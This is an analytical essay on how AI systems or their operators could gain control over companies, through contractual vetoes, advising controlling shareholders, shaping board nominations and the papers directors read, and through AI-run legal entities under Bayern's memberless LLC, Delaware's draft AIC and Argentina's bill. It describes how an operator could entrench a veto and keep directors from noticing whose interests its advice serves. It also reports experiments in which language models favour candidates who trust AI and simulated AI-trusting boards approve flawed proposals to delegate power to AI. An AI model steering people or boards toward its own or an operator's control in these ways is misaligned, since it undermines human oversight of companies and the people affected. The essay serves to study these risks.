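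The main test of how far these contracts can go involved the investment bank Moelis & Company. When Ken Moelis took it public in 2014, he had 96.8 per cent of the voting power through dual-class shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also had an agreement that required the board to get his approval before making major decisions in 18 categories. His votes alone only let him replace directors who displeased him, while the agreement let him block their decisions in advance.

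A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023, arguing that the agreement violated section 141(a), which gives the management of a company to its board. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery largely agreed. It struck down the approval rights, along with terms that obliged the board to recommend Moelis's candidates and to fill vacancies with them, but it let him keep the right to name candidates. The court also observed that the company could lawfully have given him much the same powers in its charter, because section 141(a) allows a charter to make exceptions to the board's authority.

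Many companies had similar agreements, and the Delaware legislature responded within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since August 2024, lets a company contract with current or future shareholders to restrict its actions or require someone else's approval for them. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return. The contract can't contradict the charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they agree to it.

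The new section didn't apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the fund had sued too late. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that lateness is a defence only for "voidable" acts, which the company could later approve, and not for "void" acts, which can't be made valid. The court reasoned that the company could have granted the same rights by other, lawful means, so the agreement was at worst voidable.

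The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the agreement was valid. It also avoided any substantive discussion of the amendment to section 122, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). But Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make it harder in practice for shareholders to attack such agreements as invalid on their face. For agreements signed since August 2024, section 122(18) has already removed most of the old argument against them, so a shareholder would usually have to show that the directors breached their duties by signing.

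Contracts are a more promising route for an operator than founder shares because a company can sign one long after it has listed. The operator would have to own some stock or be about to buy some, and the board would have to agree, which it might do if it badly wanted the operator's technology. The contract could even refer to that technology. For example, the wording of section 122(18) does not obviously rule out a promise not to sell any factory unless a particular forecasting system projects a loss there. The system would then have a veto over factory sales without owning a share, though the directors would have to defend their decision to grant that veto.

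### Who can replace the directors of an AI developer

Whoever controls a company that develops AI also controls its models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that at Anthropic, those with special voting rights choose the directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to train and release the company's model, Claude. A change in who controls Anthropic could eventually affect the advice that thousands of other companies get from Claude.

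In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A nonprofit controlled the business, and because a nonprofit has no shareholders to receive a tender offer, the group had to make its offer to the nonprofit's board, which rejected it within days. At the time OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the bid suggested that this control was worth a great deal. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May.

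The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. As Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. A bidder who bought the other 74 per cent couldn't choose any of them. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so the bidder would have to win them over.

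Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, but the chief executive or a substitute normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Legal power over directors may also be hard to use, as the nonprofit's board found when it dismissed the chief executive in 2023.

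Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of stock. The public bought Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on profits but ordinarily no vote. Its largest holders are Amazon and Google, whose stakes Zinner puts at 14.6 and 13.4 per cent.

The other three classes carry votes and no claim on profits. Class F consists of a single share, which the seven founders hold through a company they formed for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. The founders keep this majority however little equity they own, and new shares can't dilute it. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent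 of their stake. If they all do so, they will own about 2 per cent of the equity and still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes the other four directors through a single Class T share that never expires. The trustees also choose their own successors. Loops examined the charter as it stood shortly before the offering and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust.

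*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats, or its removal without cause of the director in that seat, and send the decision to an employee vote. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. The trust therefore controls three seats outright and the founders another three, while employees may decide the seventh. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee.

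*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. This may overstate how secure the founders are, because their special share lapses once their jointly owned company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups with three-year terms, which slows any attempt by shareholders to vote it out. In Mowshowitz's reading, the trust will run the company from that point.

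Meta, which develops the Llama models, has a more conventional structure. According to its 2025 proxy statement, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent of the votes with roughly 13.5 per cent of the equity, nearly all of it in shares that carry ten votes each. His majority lets him elect or remove the whole board alone.

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it merged with Musk's company xAI. In earlier years, SpaceX told American communications regulators that Musk held less than half of its equity but more than three-quarters of the votes. The merger changed the exact figures. A majority that large ordinarily lets one person choose the directors, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

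### Advising the person with the votes

The automated bloc at the pump maker could only influence an election, but an AI system that directed a founder who held most of the votes would decide it. The system would own nothing and the founder would keep the formal authority, but the real authority would belong to the system or to whoever had shaped its advice.

People already vote shares they don't own. Rijo reports, for example, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities. An AI system can't hold a proxy because it isn't a legal person, but a founder could follow its recommendation on every vote without giving it a proxy.

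When one person holds most of a company's votes, a dispute over who speaks for that person can decide who runs the company. In 2016 Sumner Redstone, who was in his nineties, controlled about 80 per cent of the votes at the media company Viacom. He removed Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, from the trust that would later control those votes. Dauman sued, claiming that Redstone was no longer mentally competent and that his daughter Shari was manipulating him, which she denied. They settled that August, and Dauman left the company.

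Redstone was unusual because of his poor health, and most controlling shareholders would be harder to steer. A founder with billions of dollars in one company has much more reason than an index-fund investor to study each vote. Founders also tend to have strong opinions about who should sit on their boards. No controlling shareholder is known to have left such a choice to an AI system, so this part of the case is still speculation.

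The number of people a system would have to influence varies between the AI developers, and at Meta it is one. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, but the trustees choose most of the board. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. An adviser that kept the founders divided would leave the decision to public shareholders. Funds hold many of those shareholders' votes, and they may also use automated recommendations.

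Leaders of AI developers are also the most likely to consult their own company's model. The staff who train the model might then influence, perhaps without intending to, the people who choose the board that supervises them.

A founder who relies on an AI system's advice can ignore it as soon as they grow suspicious. An operator that wanted to keep its influence would do better to secure it by contract while the founder still trusted the system. For instance, it could get the board to grant the operator a veto under section 122(18), which would remain in force even if the founder changed their mind a year later.

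## The case that control would pass through the board

A board is captured when its directors hold office in law but follow the wishes of someone they ought to supervise, most often the chief executive. That person then has no need to win votes or negotiate a veto. Capture can happen when the person influences who joins the board or controls what the directors know, and neither requires owning shares.

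At the pump maker, a majority of the nine directors can sell a factory, dismiss the chief executive and choose a new one. Directors must be natural persons, so an AI system can't join the board, but the rule doesn't stop one from shortlisting board candidates or drafting the papers that directors read before they vote.

### Choosing the directors

Shareholders elect the directors, but in most years they vote on a single list proposed by the board. Stock exchange rules generally require independent directors to choose or recommend the nominees. A chief executive can still suggest candidates, and few people join a board over its chief executive's objections.

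*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) defines "co-option" as the fraction of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. If six of the pump maker's nine directors joined after its chief executive took office, co-option is two-thirds, even if all six count as independent under the exchange's rules. As co-option rose, a chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance, pay rose without becoming correspondingly more sensitive to results, and the company invested more. The fraction of directors who were independent and had also joined before the chief executive took office explained the quality of monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors.

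Some of these boards may have been lenient partly because they were satisfied with the chief executive's performance, and not only out of loyalty. Chief executives who do well tend to stay longer, and the longer they stay, the more new directors join the board.

An AI system could gain a similar influence over nominations if a committee asked it to cut 400 profiles to a shortlist of six, because the committee would then choose only among those six. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, imagines a board that fills a vacant seat with the person an AI system suggests, despite feeling uneasy about them, and asks whether the decision is still the board's own. Chatbot advice has already contributed to one change of directors. According to Stites & Harbison's *Buyer's Use of AI Backfires in Failed Attempt to Avoid $250 Million*, the company Krafton was following a chatbot's strategy when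 it dismissed a subsidiary's managers and replaced members of the subsidiary's board. A Delaware court later ruled against Krafton.

Large investors that get board seats by contract often designate their own officers or employees as directors, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026). An operator that invested in the pump maker could ask for such a seat. But designated directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and all its shareholders, not to the investor that appointed them, and the Delaware Court of Chancery applied that principle in three cases in 2026.

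In *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, holders of preferred shares had the right to designate a director, who then voted with the rest of the board to reduce and finally eliminate their special rights. The shareholders argued that their agreement implicitly obliged the director to protect them. The court disagreed, writing that Delaware law "does not generally recognize constituency directors" (reproduced in *Fiduciary Duties*, a 2026 post on the DealLawyers.com blog). The agreement let the shareholders choose a director but did not require that director to do what they wanted.

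In *Zync v. Porsche*, an investor had put one of its employees on Zync's three-member board. Zync alleged that this director refused to approve financing without the investor's consent, gave the investor confidential information about its competitors, and so helped put Zync out of business. The court let claims proceed against both the director and the investor, but the allegations have not yet been tried. Mayer Brown warns that an investor who instructs a director to harm the company may be liable for aiding a breach of duty.

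The third case, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, arose at a family supermarket business. Over several years, the chief executive's sisters had appointed three outside directors to the company's five-member board. Some of the three consulted the sisters, and all three eventually voted to dismiss the chief executive. After a trial, the court upheld the dismissal because the directors had acted in good faith and weren't simply the sisters' agents.

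These rulings make it risky for an operator to give a director orders. They do much less to stop the operator from picking a director who already agrees with it, or from talking to that director about the company, as the sisters did.

Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code also lets a company's charter give one director more votes than the others, so a director with nine votes could outvote the pump maker's other eight directors. If a class of shares elected that director, only holders of that class can remove the director without cause. Shareholders of a listed company would probably reject unequal votes, but an operator could write them into the charter of a company that it founded. Any board can also delegate most of its powers, including the power to sell one of three factories, to a one-member committee.

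### Supplying what they know

Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about a company from its executives. In *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971), the business scholar Myles Mace reported from interviews that outside directors rarely asked discerning questions. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1993 that the chief executive nearly always set the board's agenda and decided what information it received. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had breached their duty by failing to inform themselves before agreeing to sell the company. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without studying the merger agreement.

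Better evidence comes from *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), in which Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. Because the rules imposed the change, it is harder to attribute the results to successful companies choosing different boards. Performance improved where information about the company was easy to get and worsened where it was hard to get, which suggests that a board seat is of little use to a director who can't find out what is going on.

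Directors depend on management even for their knowledge of AI. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff in March and April. At public companies, 77 per cent said their boards had recently learnt about AI from management briefings, and 26 per cent said their boards had learnt from outside experts.

Executives increasingly use AI to prepare the papers directors read. Akin's *AI in the Boardroom and the Courtroom* (2026) reports that speakers at a corporate law conference in March described this as current practice, and Akin advises directors to ask how their briefings were made. Directors also use AI on the same papers. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors of American public companies, in which 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work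 in the previous six months, up from 66 per cent in September 2025. Roughly 30 per cent had used it to summarise board materials, and 45 per cent to prepare for discussions or compare the company with others. Only 6 per cent reported a formal AI policy for the board.

Other surveys differ on how much directors use AI. OnBoard, which sells software to boards, put overall use among directors at 92 per cent in its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026). ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were the most common tools, used by 58 and 53 per cent of respondents. NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* reported that 75 per cent of respondents used AI in some form, but only 19 per cent used it weekly. NHH acknowledged that volunteers interested in AI had probably skewed the sample. In Deloitte's survey, 71 per cent of public company respondents didn't know whether their directors had used AI for meetings.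 Only 8 per cent said that their company expected directors to check AI output.

The surveys give little sign that AI systems make boards' decisions. In 2025 only 13 per cent of the directors in Corporate Board Member's *A Pulse Check On AI In The Boardroom* used AI for purposes such as predictive analysis. But an AI summary can change a director's vote. Suppose page 71 of the paper on the pump maker's factory attributes most of the plant's loss to a one-off repair. A director who reads only a two-page summary may never learn about the repair. If management used the same model to draft the paper, the draft and the summary might leave out the same things.

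### Who answers for a machine's advice

Directors can't check everything, and Delaware law doesn't require them to. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. They can also rely on anyone else chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf, if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise. Uebler (2010) gives the example of valuing a company, which is so uncertain that boards often have to depend on outside experts.

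Whether this protection extends to advice from an AI system is disputed. Mojica argues in *AI In The C-Suite* that it doesn't, because the statute covers advice from a "person" and every case so far has involved information from humans. An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and it can't bear responsibility as an expert does. California's equivalent rule also lists specific kinds of people, according to JD Supra. An article on Mondaq concludes that directors should rely on the people who use and check an AI system rather than directly on its output.

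Langenbucher also considers whether an AI system is a technical tool like a spreadsheet, in which case the board is responsible for whatever it decides, or is more like an officer or expert. Langenbucher rejects both comparisons because directors can question a human expert about causes but can't have the same kind of dialogue with an opaque model. German courts expect directors to use such questioning to check that an expert's advice is plausible. The objection is weaker now than in 2024 because current models answer follow-up questions at length, though a fluent explanation may not describe how the model actually reached its answer.

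*AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) argues that as AI becomes more accurate and affordable, directors who don't use it may fail in their duty to inform themselves. They could then lose the protection of the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted properly and don't second-guess their decisions. The paper also cites experiments in which people tended to rely entirely on AI advice, especially on questions involving a lot of numbers. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) proposes that courts keep deferring to directors only where AI informs their judgement and does not replace it.

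The dispute may matter less for control than for liability. If the pump maker's finance chief runs a forecasting system and presents its recommendation to the board, the directors are relying on an officer, which section 141(e) protects. Mojica leaves open what happens when the expert has relied on AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the law doesn't protect blind reliance. But if the finance chief checks nothing and the directors don't know that, the directors may well keep their protection while the system has most of the real authority.

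Directors also have limited reason to fear a lawsuit. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risks. In August the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Boeing's directors. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represents Boeing, report the court's view that directors aren't liable for failed oversight if they reasonably believe they are doing their duty. Even if directors lose the protection of section 141(e), that doesn't by itself get the factory back.

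### Rewarding trust in AI

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, favour people who trust AI. They also tested what a board of such people might approve.

The researchers started with 566 real résumés from 24 lines of work, none of which mentioned AI. A model rewrote each candidate's introduction in four ways without changing the person's qualifications. One version expressed trust in AI, one was sceptical and stressed human oversight, one was neutral about using AI, and one didn't mention it. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé. The researchers scored each pairing as wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons, so zero means no preference.

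The trusting version beat the sceptical one with every model, by margins of between 42 and 81. The sceptical version also lost to the neutral version (by between 16 and 81) and to the one that didn't mention AI (by between 6 and 62). The trusting version beat the neutral one by 37 with GPT-4o but lost to it by 34 with Gemini 3 Flash. The models therefore penalised scepticism more consistently than they rewarded trust. GPT-4o's results were much the same for chefs and fitness workers, whose jobs have little to do with AI.

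The effect was far weaker when the two candidates were different people. When both came from the same line of work, qualifications decided most contests. In these contests, GPT-4o's preference for trust over scepticism fell from 81 to 6, and only one model scored above 8.

Mao and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by having GPT-4o score candidates' skills, impact and professionalism separately from their attitude to AI. The trusting version's lead over the version that didn't mention AI fell from 81 to 14, but its lead over the sceptical version fell only to 54.

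In the second phase, GPT-4o simulated all the participants. It wrote short proposals from executives, some to transfer executive decisions to autonomous AI agents and others to make ordinary changes to operations. Some of each kind were sound. The rest were persuasive, but each contained one fatal flaw detectable in the text, such as a breach of regulations, inconsistent figures or unlimited authority for unsafe actions. An AI adviser gave every board the same analysis of each proposal. Each board had five simulated members who shared the same attitude to AI and decided by majority vote. The boards saw each of 77 texts once with an AI named as its author and once with a human, which made a pool of 154 proposals.

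| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals to delegate to AI agents approved | Other flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 100% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 13.2% | 16.7% |

Trusting boards approved 86.5 per cent of all flawed proposals, and sceptical boards approved 14.9 per cent. Sceptical boards approved as many sound proposals as trusting boards did. They approved 5.3 per cent of flawed delegation proposals labelled as written by an AI, and 21.1 per cent of the same texts labelled as written by a human. The label made no difference to the trusting boards' decisions.

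The percentages imply only 19 distinct flawed proposals to delegate power, so one proposal moves a result by about five points. The instructions also explain part of the gap between trusting and sceptical members, because trusting members were told that human judgement is often slow or biased, and sceptical members that human oversight is "non-negotiable". The neutral boards' votes are harder to attribute to their instructions, which called for routine review and took no strong position on AI. Those boards still approved nearly all the flawed delegation proposals.

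This is weak evidence about human directors. Unlike directors, five copies of one model don't worry about lawsuits or remember the last project that went wrong, and Mao and colleagues don't present them as faithful models of people. GPT-4o is also an old model. No candidate from the first phase joined a board in the second, and the résumés were for ordinary jobs, not directorships. The experiment bears more directly on AI systems that review proposals for a board. A board that asked five copies of GPT-4o to vet the factory sale, all with the same instructions, might get five approvals that provided little more evidence than one.

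### How the two could reinforce each other

Mao and colleagues suggest that AI influence over who joins a board could weaken the board's scrutiny of AI, which could in turn increase that influence. At the pump maker, this could happen without anyone intending it. An AI system might screen candidates for a board vacancy and slightly favor those who express no doubts about AI. The new directors would question AI-drafted papers less closely and approve more proposals to give work to AI agents. The agents would then prepare more of what the board reads, including the brief for the next director search.

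The loop's strength depends on how much the screening changes the board. Suppose that trusting and sceptical candidates are equally common and that the screener has GPT-4o's preference between different people, with ties settled by a coin toss. Each seat then goes to a trusting candidate with probability (1 + 0.057)/2, or about 53 per cent. Trusting directors would have about a 57 per cent chance of filling at least five of nine seats, compared with 50 per cent without the bias. With GPT-4o's preference between otherwise identical résumés, each seat goes to a trusting candidate about 90 per cent of the time, and a trusting majority is almost certain. The first estimate is more realistic because real boards choose between different people, usually after interviews. Filling nine seats would also take years.

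A nominating committee could interrupt this process by looking for a director who asks awkward questions, or shareholders could do so by putting up their own candidates in a contested election. Mao and colleagues tested only boards whose members all had the same attitude, so it is unknown how much difference one sceptic on a board of nine would make.

AI could also weaken management's control over what directors know. Duchin and his co-authors found that outside directors do better where information is easy to get, so a director with an independent AI system might be harder for management to capture than one who has only management's papers. The director could use that system to test the case for closing the factory before the meeting. But the system would need reliable figures, and those might come from the same system that drafted the proposal.

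Directors can trust AI without being loyal to a particular operator. A board that likes automation might switch to a cheaper AI supplier next year, which would show that the first supplier never controlled it. The loop would let one party capture the board if that party directed both the screening of candidates and the drafting of papers, and used them to get its way. A chief executive is probably best placed to do this, since chief executives already influence both. An outside operator would first have to persuade the company to hire it for both jobs, and then keep the directors from noticing whose interests its advice served.

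## The case that the law could let AI systems run companies outright

An operator that wanted to capture the pump maker's board would have to keep its directors agreeable for years. It would not need directors if the law let software manage a company directly. Some legal scholars argue that American law already allows this by accident, and officials in Delaware and Argentina have proposed to allow it deliberately.

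### Bayern's company with no members

The accidental route uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. An LLC doesn't need a board, so the rule that a corporation's directors must be natural persons doesn't affect it.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how someone could put software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC). A person forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program determines. The person gives the company the program, the computers it runs on and some money, then resigns as a member. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but it has no owner, and its instructions come from the program.

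Fagan's automated newsletter, for example, could hold its servers and subscription income through such a company. The company, not the program, would be the legal person, and the program would hold no office in it. The program's output would determine what the company did, much as a published price index can determine what a buyer pays under a contract.

The founder's resignation is the weak point, because LLC statutes normally dissolve a company that has lost all its members. Under the uniform act of 2006, a model that many states have adopted, this happens after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answered that the founder can override this limit in the operating agreement, because it isn't on the act's list of rules that an agreement can't change. New York gives the last member's legal representative 180 days to step in, but the agreement can set a different period, which could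 be very long.

Matthew Scherer objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that this reading stretches the statutes beyond anything legislators intended, and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. The wording is also a difficulty, because the uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it is odd for one to keep governing a company that has no members. Bayern answered that the idea is not contradictory, because the statutes themselves allow a company to exist without members for a time. He also had a fallback, in which two LLCs are each the sole member of the other, so that both have a member but no human owns either.

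A broader objection is that legislatures, not clever drafters, should decide whether software gets legal powers. Bayern replied that his technique gives software no rights of its own, only the practical use of powers the company already has.

No reported court decision has addressed such a company. Judges dislike readings that defeat a statute's purpose, so Scherer's prediction seems the better one if a case ever reached them. But someone would have to bring the case, and this company has no members. The uniform act preserves a court's power to dissolve an LLC whose business is unlawful or impracticable, but only when a member applies. The state could also dissolve the company for unpaid fees, but the program would presumably pay them.

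### LoPucki's moving target

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that algorithmic entities, meaning legal entities with no human controllers, would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison is most useful. He also argued that governments would find it very hard to abolish this legal form once it existed.

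His argument starts from how easily companies can change their home state. Many American states let a company convert into another state's company by filing papers, while keeping its property and contracts. Courts elsewhere generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, including who may manage it. If one state banned algorithmic control, the newsletter company could register in another and keep serving the same subscribers.

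A state that bans algorithmic entities might not be able to identify them. Governments, particularly in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register, so an algorithmic entity could look like any other company. This problem got worse in March 2025, when the U.S. Treasury exempted American companies from a federal duty to report their owners. States also earn fees from companies and compete to attract them. LoPucki concluded that one permissive jurisdiction could undermine the rules of all the strict ones.

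The argument is more convincing about registration than about assets. A company can change its legal home in an afternoon, but its bank accounts, warehouses and customers stay where they were, and courts there can still freeze or seize any assets within their reach. A newsletter paid in cryptocurrency is much less exposed to this than a pump factory.

### Owned by humans, run by AIs

Other scholars would deliberately give AI agents companies, so that people harmed by an agent's mistakes have someone to sue. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, begins with the difficulty of working out which AI did what, since an agent can copy itself, divide a job among many instances and disappear when the job is done. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and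 appear in court under its own name.

Registration would link everything done through an A-corp to a human owner. The paper also predicts that A-corps would sort AIs into stable groups. An A-corp has limited money and must pay for the harm it causes, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to shut out any AI with different goals. Courts could then treat the company as one actor with consistent aims, however many AI instances it contained.

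The second benefit depends on AIs caring about money, at least as a means to their goals, and changing their behaviour to avoid losing it, whereas the first requires only an accurate register. But an owner could still put dangerous work into an A-corp with almost no assets, so that victims would know whom to sue but recover almost nothing.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

A draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is meant to address that problem by requiring capital. The draft, dated June 2, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) and a supervised programme, or "sandbox", for testing it. An AI agent, which the draft calls the manager, would run the company's business and keep a signed record of every action it took.

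An AIC would have one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware company. During the test, only organisations could apply. The pump maker, for instance, might move its spare-parts trade into an AIC. The agent would set prices, sign contracts and pay suppliers, and the pump maker would own the AIC. If the agent stopped working, the pump maker would have to run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days.

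The member must put in enough cash or cash-equivalent securities to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and add more when necessary. Delaware's Secretary of State would set a minimum amount. If that were $1 million and the spare-parts company had liabilities of $3 million, the company would need assets of more than $4 million, including at least $1 million in cash or cash-equivalent securities. The company would also have to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. It couldn't pay profits to the pump maker if doing so would break any of these requirements. Its creditors could enforce the pump maker's duty to contribute.

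In return, the pump maker generally wouldn't be liable for what the AIC did. It would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Because a machine's intent is hard to prove, the draft would have courts presume that the agent intended its actions and the consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen.

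Several provisions would stop an AIC from turning into Bayern's ownerless company. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement can't change that. One AIC can't be the member of another, so two AICs can't own each other. The draft includes no procedure for converting an AIC into another state's company, so it at least doesn't provide LoPucki's escape route itself. Future amendments would also bind existing AICs.

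These rules have a gap, though, because an AIC's member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, the kind of company Bayern's argument is about. If his technique worked, a memberless LLC could become the member of an AIC, provided the officials who choose the participants approved it.

To enter the sandbox, an applicant would have to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials suspend or revoke its participation. Officials could also order the AIC dissolved. An AIC in the sandbox could not engage in banking, and it could trade only with other organisations because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. The programme would run for 30 months, and each test could last at most 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after its passage unless lawmakers extended it.

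By the three tests of control, the agent would determine most of an AIC's decisions, while the member would choose the agent and could usually undo its work. The member could change the agent's training or close the company. But the operating agreement sets the conditions for its own amendment, and the list of terms it can't alter doesn't include the member's power to dissolve the company. The agent's supplier might therefore ask a member to give up both powers. During the test, the sandbox rules would still require that the member be able to terminate the agent, but the part of the draft that creates AICs doesn't include that requirement. State officials hope to move that part into permanent law if the test goes well, and lawmakers would have to add the requirement to keep it in force.

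Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that autonomous businesses will exist whether or not the law recognises them, and that a ban would push them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A registered company with capital would at least give injured people something to sue. LoPucki was alarmed that such businesses could move between jurisdictions, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez treat this as a reason to act first.

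John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez both have an interest in the outcome. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership that is developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee that admits applicants. She has said that a new kind of entity would be a "huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Taxes and fees from companies already supply about a third of those revenues, more than $2 billion. This is the competition for registrations that LoPucki described, although Delaware's response so far is only a small supervised test.

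Under the June draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. The plan's promoters have described the agent's powers more broadly. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could do just about anything a company does, even file lawsuits, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction.

None of this is law, and a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027.

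### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's companies law. AI-run companies are one part of it. According to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a company could operate through AI agents without employees, as long as its name included the word "Automated". The bill would also create a separate form of company that runs on a blockchain, modelled on token-governed organisations, the kind that attackers took over at Beanstalk and elsewhere.

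Argentina's plan still requires humans, despite the government's phrase "non-human corporation". Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that the blockchain form needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who sets up the company and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The bill requires the company's administrative body to consist of humans, whose names go on a public register.

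The promoter's liability is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the promoter stops being liable to outsiders once the company is properly registered. After that, the company's own assets must cover any harm its software does. Its administrators pay personally only for faults such as deliberate wrongdoing or abuse of their powers.

News reports have also confused the company with the software. The bill gives companies that use AI the legal personality that any company has, but ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a story from the news agency EFE, describes it as giving legal personality to AI. The bill would still be a large change. El Cronista explains that Argentine law does not currently allow a company without persons behind it, and Stanciuc reports that the bill would make human shareholders optional.

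Argentina's plan would also give the state less power than Delaware's. Delaware would admit companies one at a time, for a fixed period, and could shut them down. Argentina's bill is meant to be permanent, and Marval notes that it would forbid registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict what the law allows. The bill would let single-member companies own other single-member companies, whereas Delaware's plan would bar one AIC from owning another. Argentina might therefore allow chains of automated companies, and a court could take years to trace one back to a responsible person.

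Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. At a hearing on August 11, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen complained that the reform's only use was to free business owners from liability, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, replied in effect that founders were already leaving for places with laws like Delaware's. In ECIJA's *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), the lawyer Mauricio París objected on principle, calling full legal personality for entities without consciousness or morality "a surrender of the law to technology".

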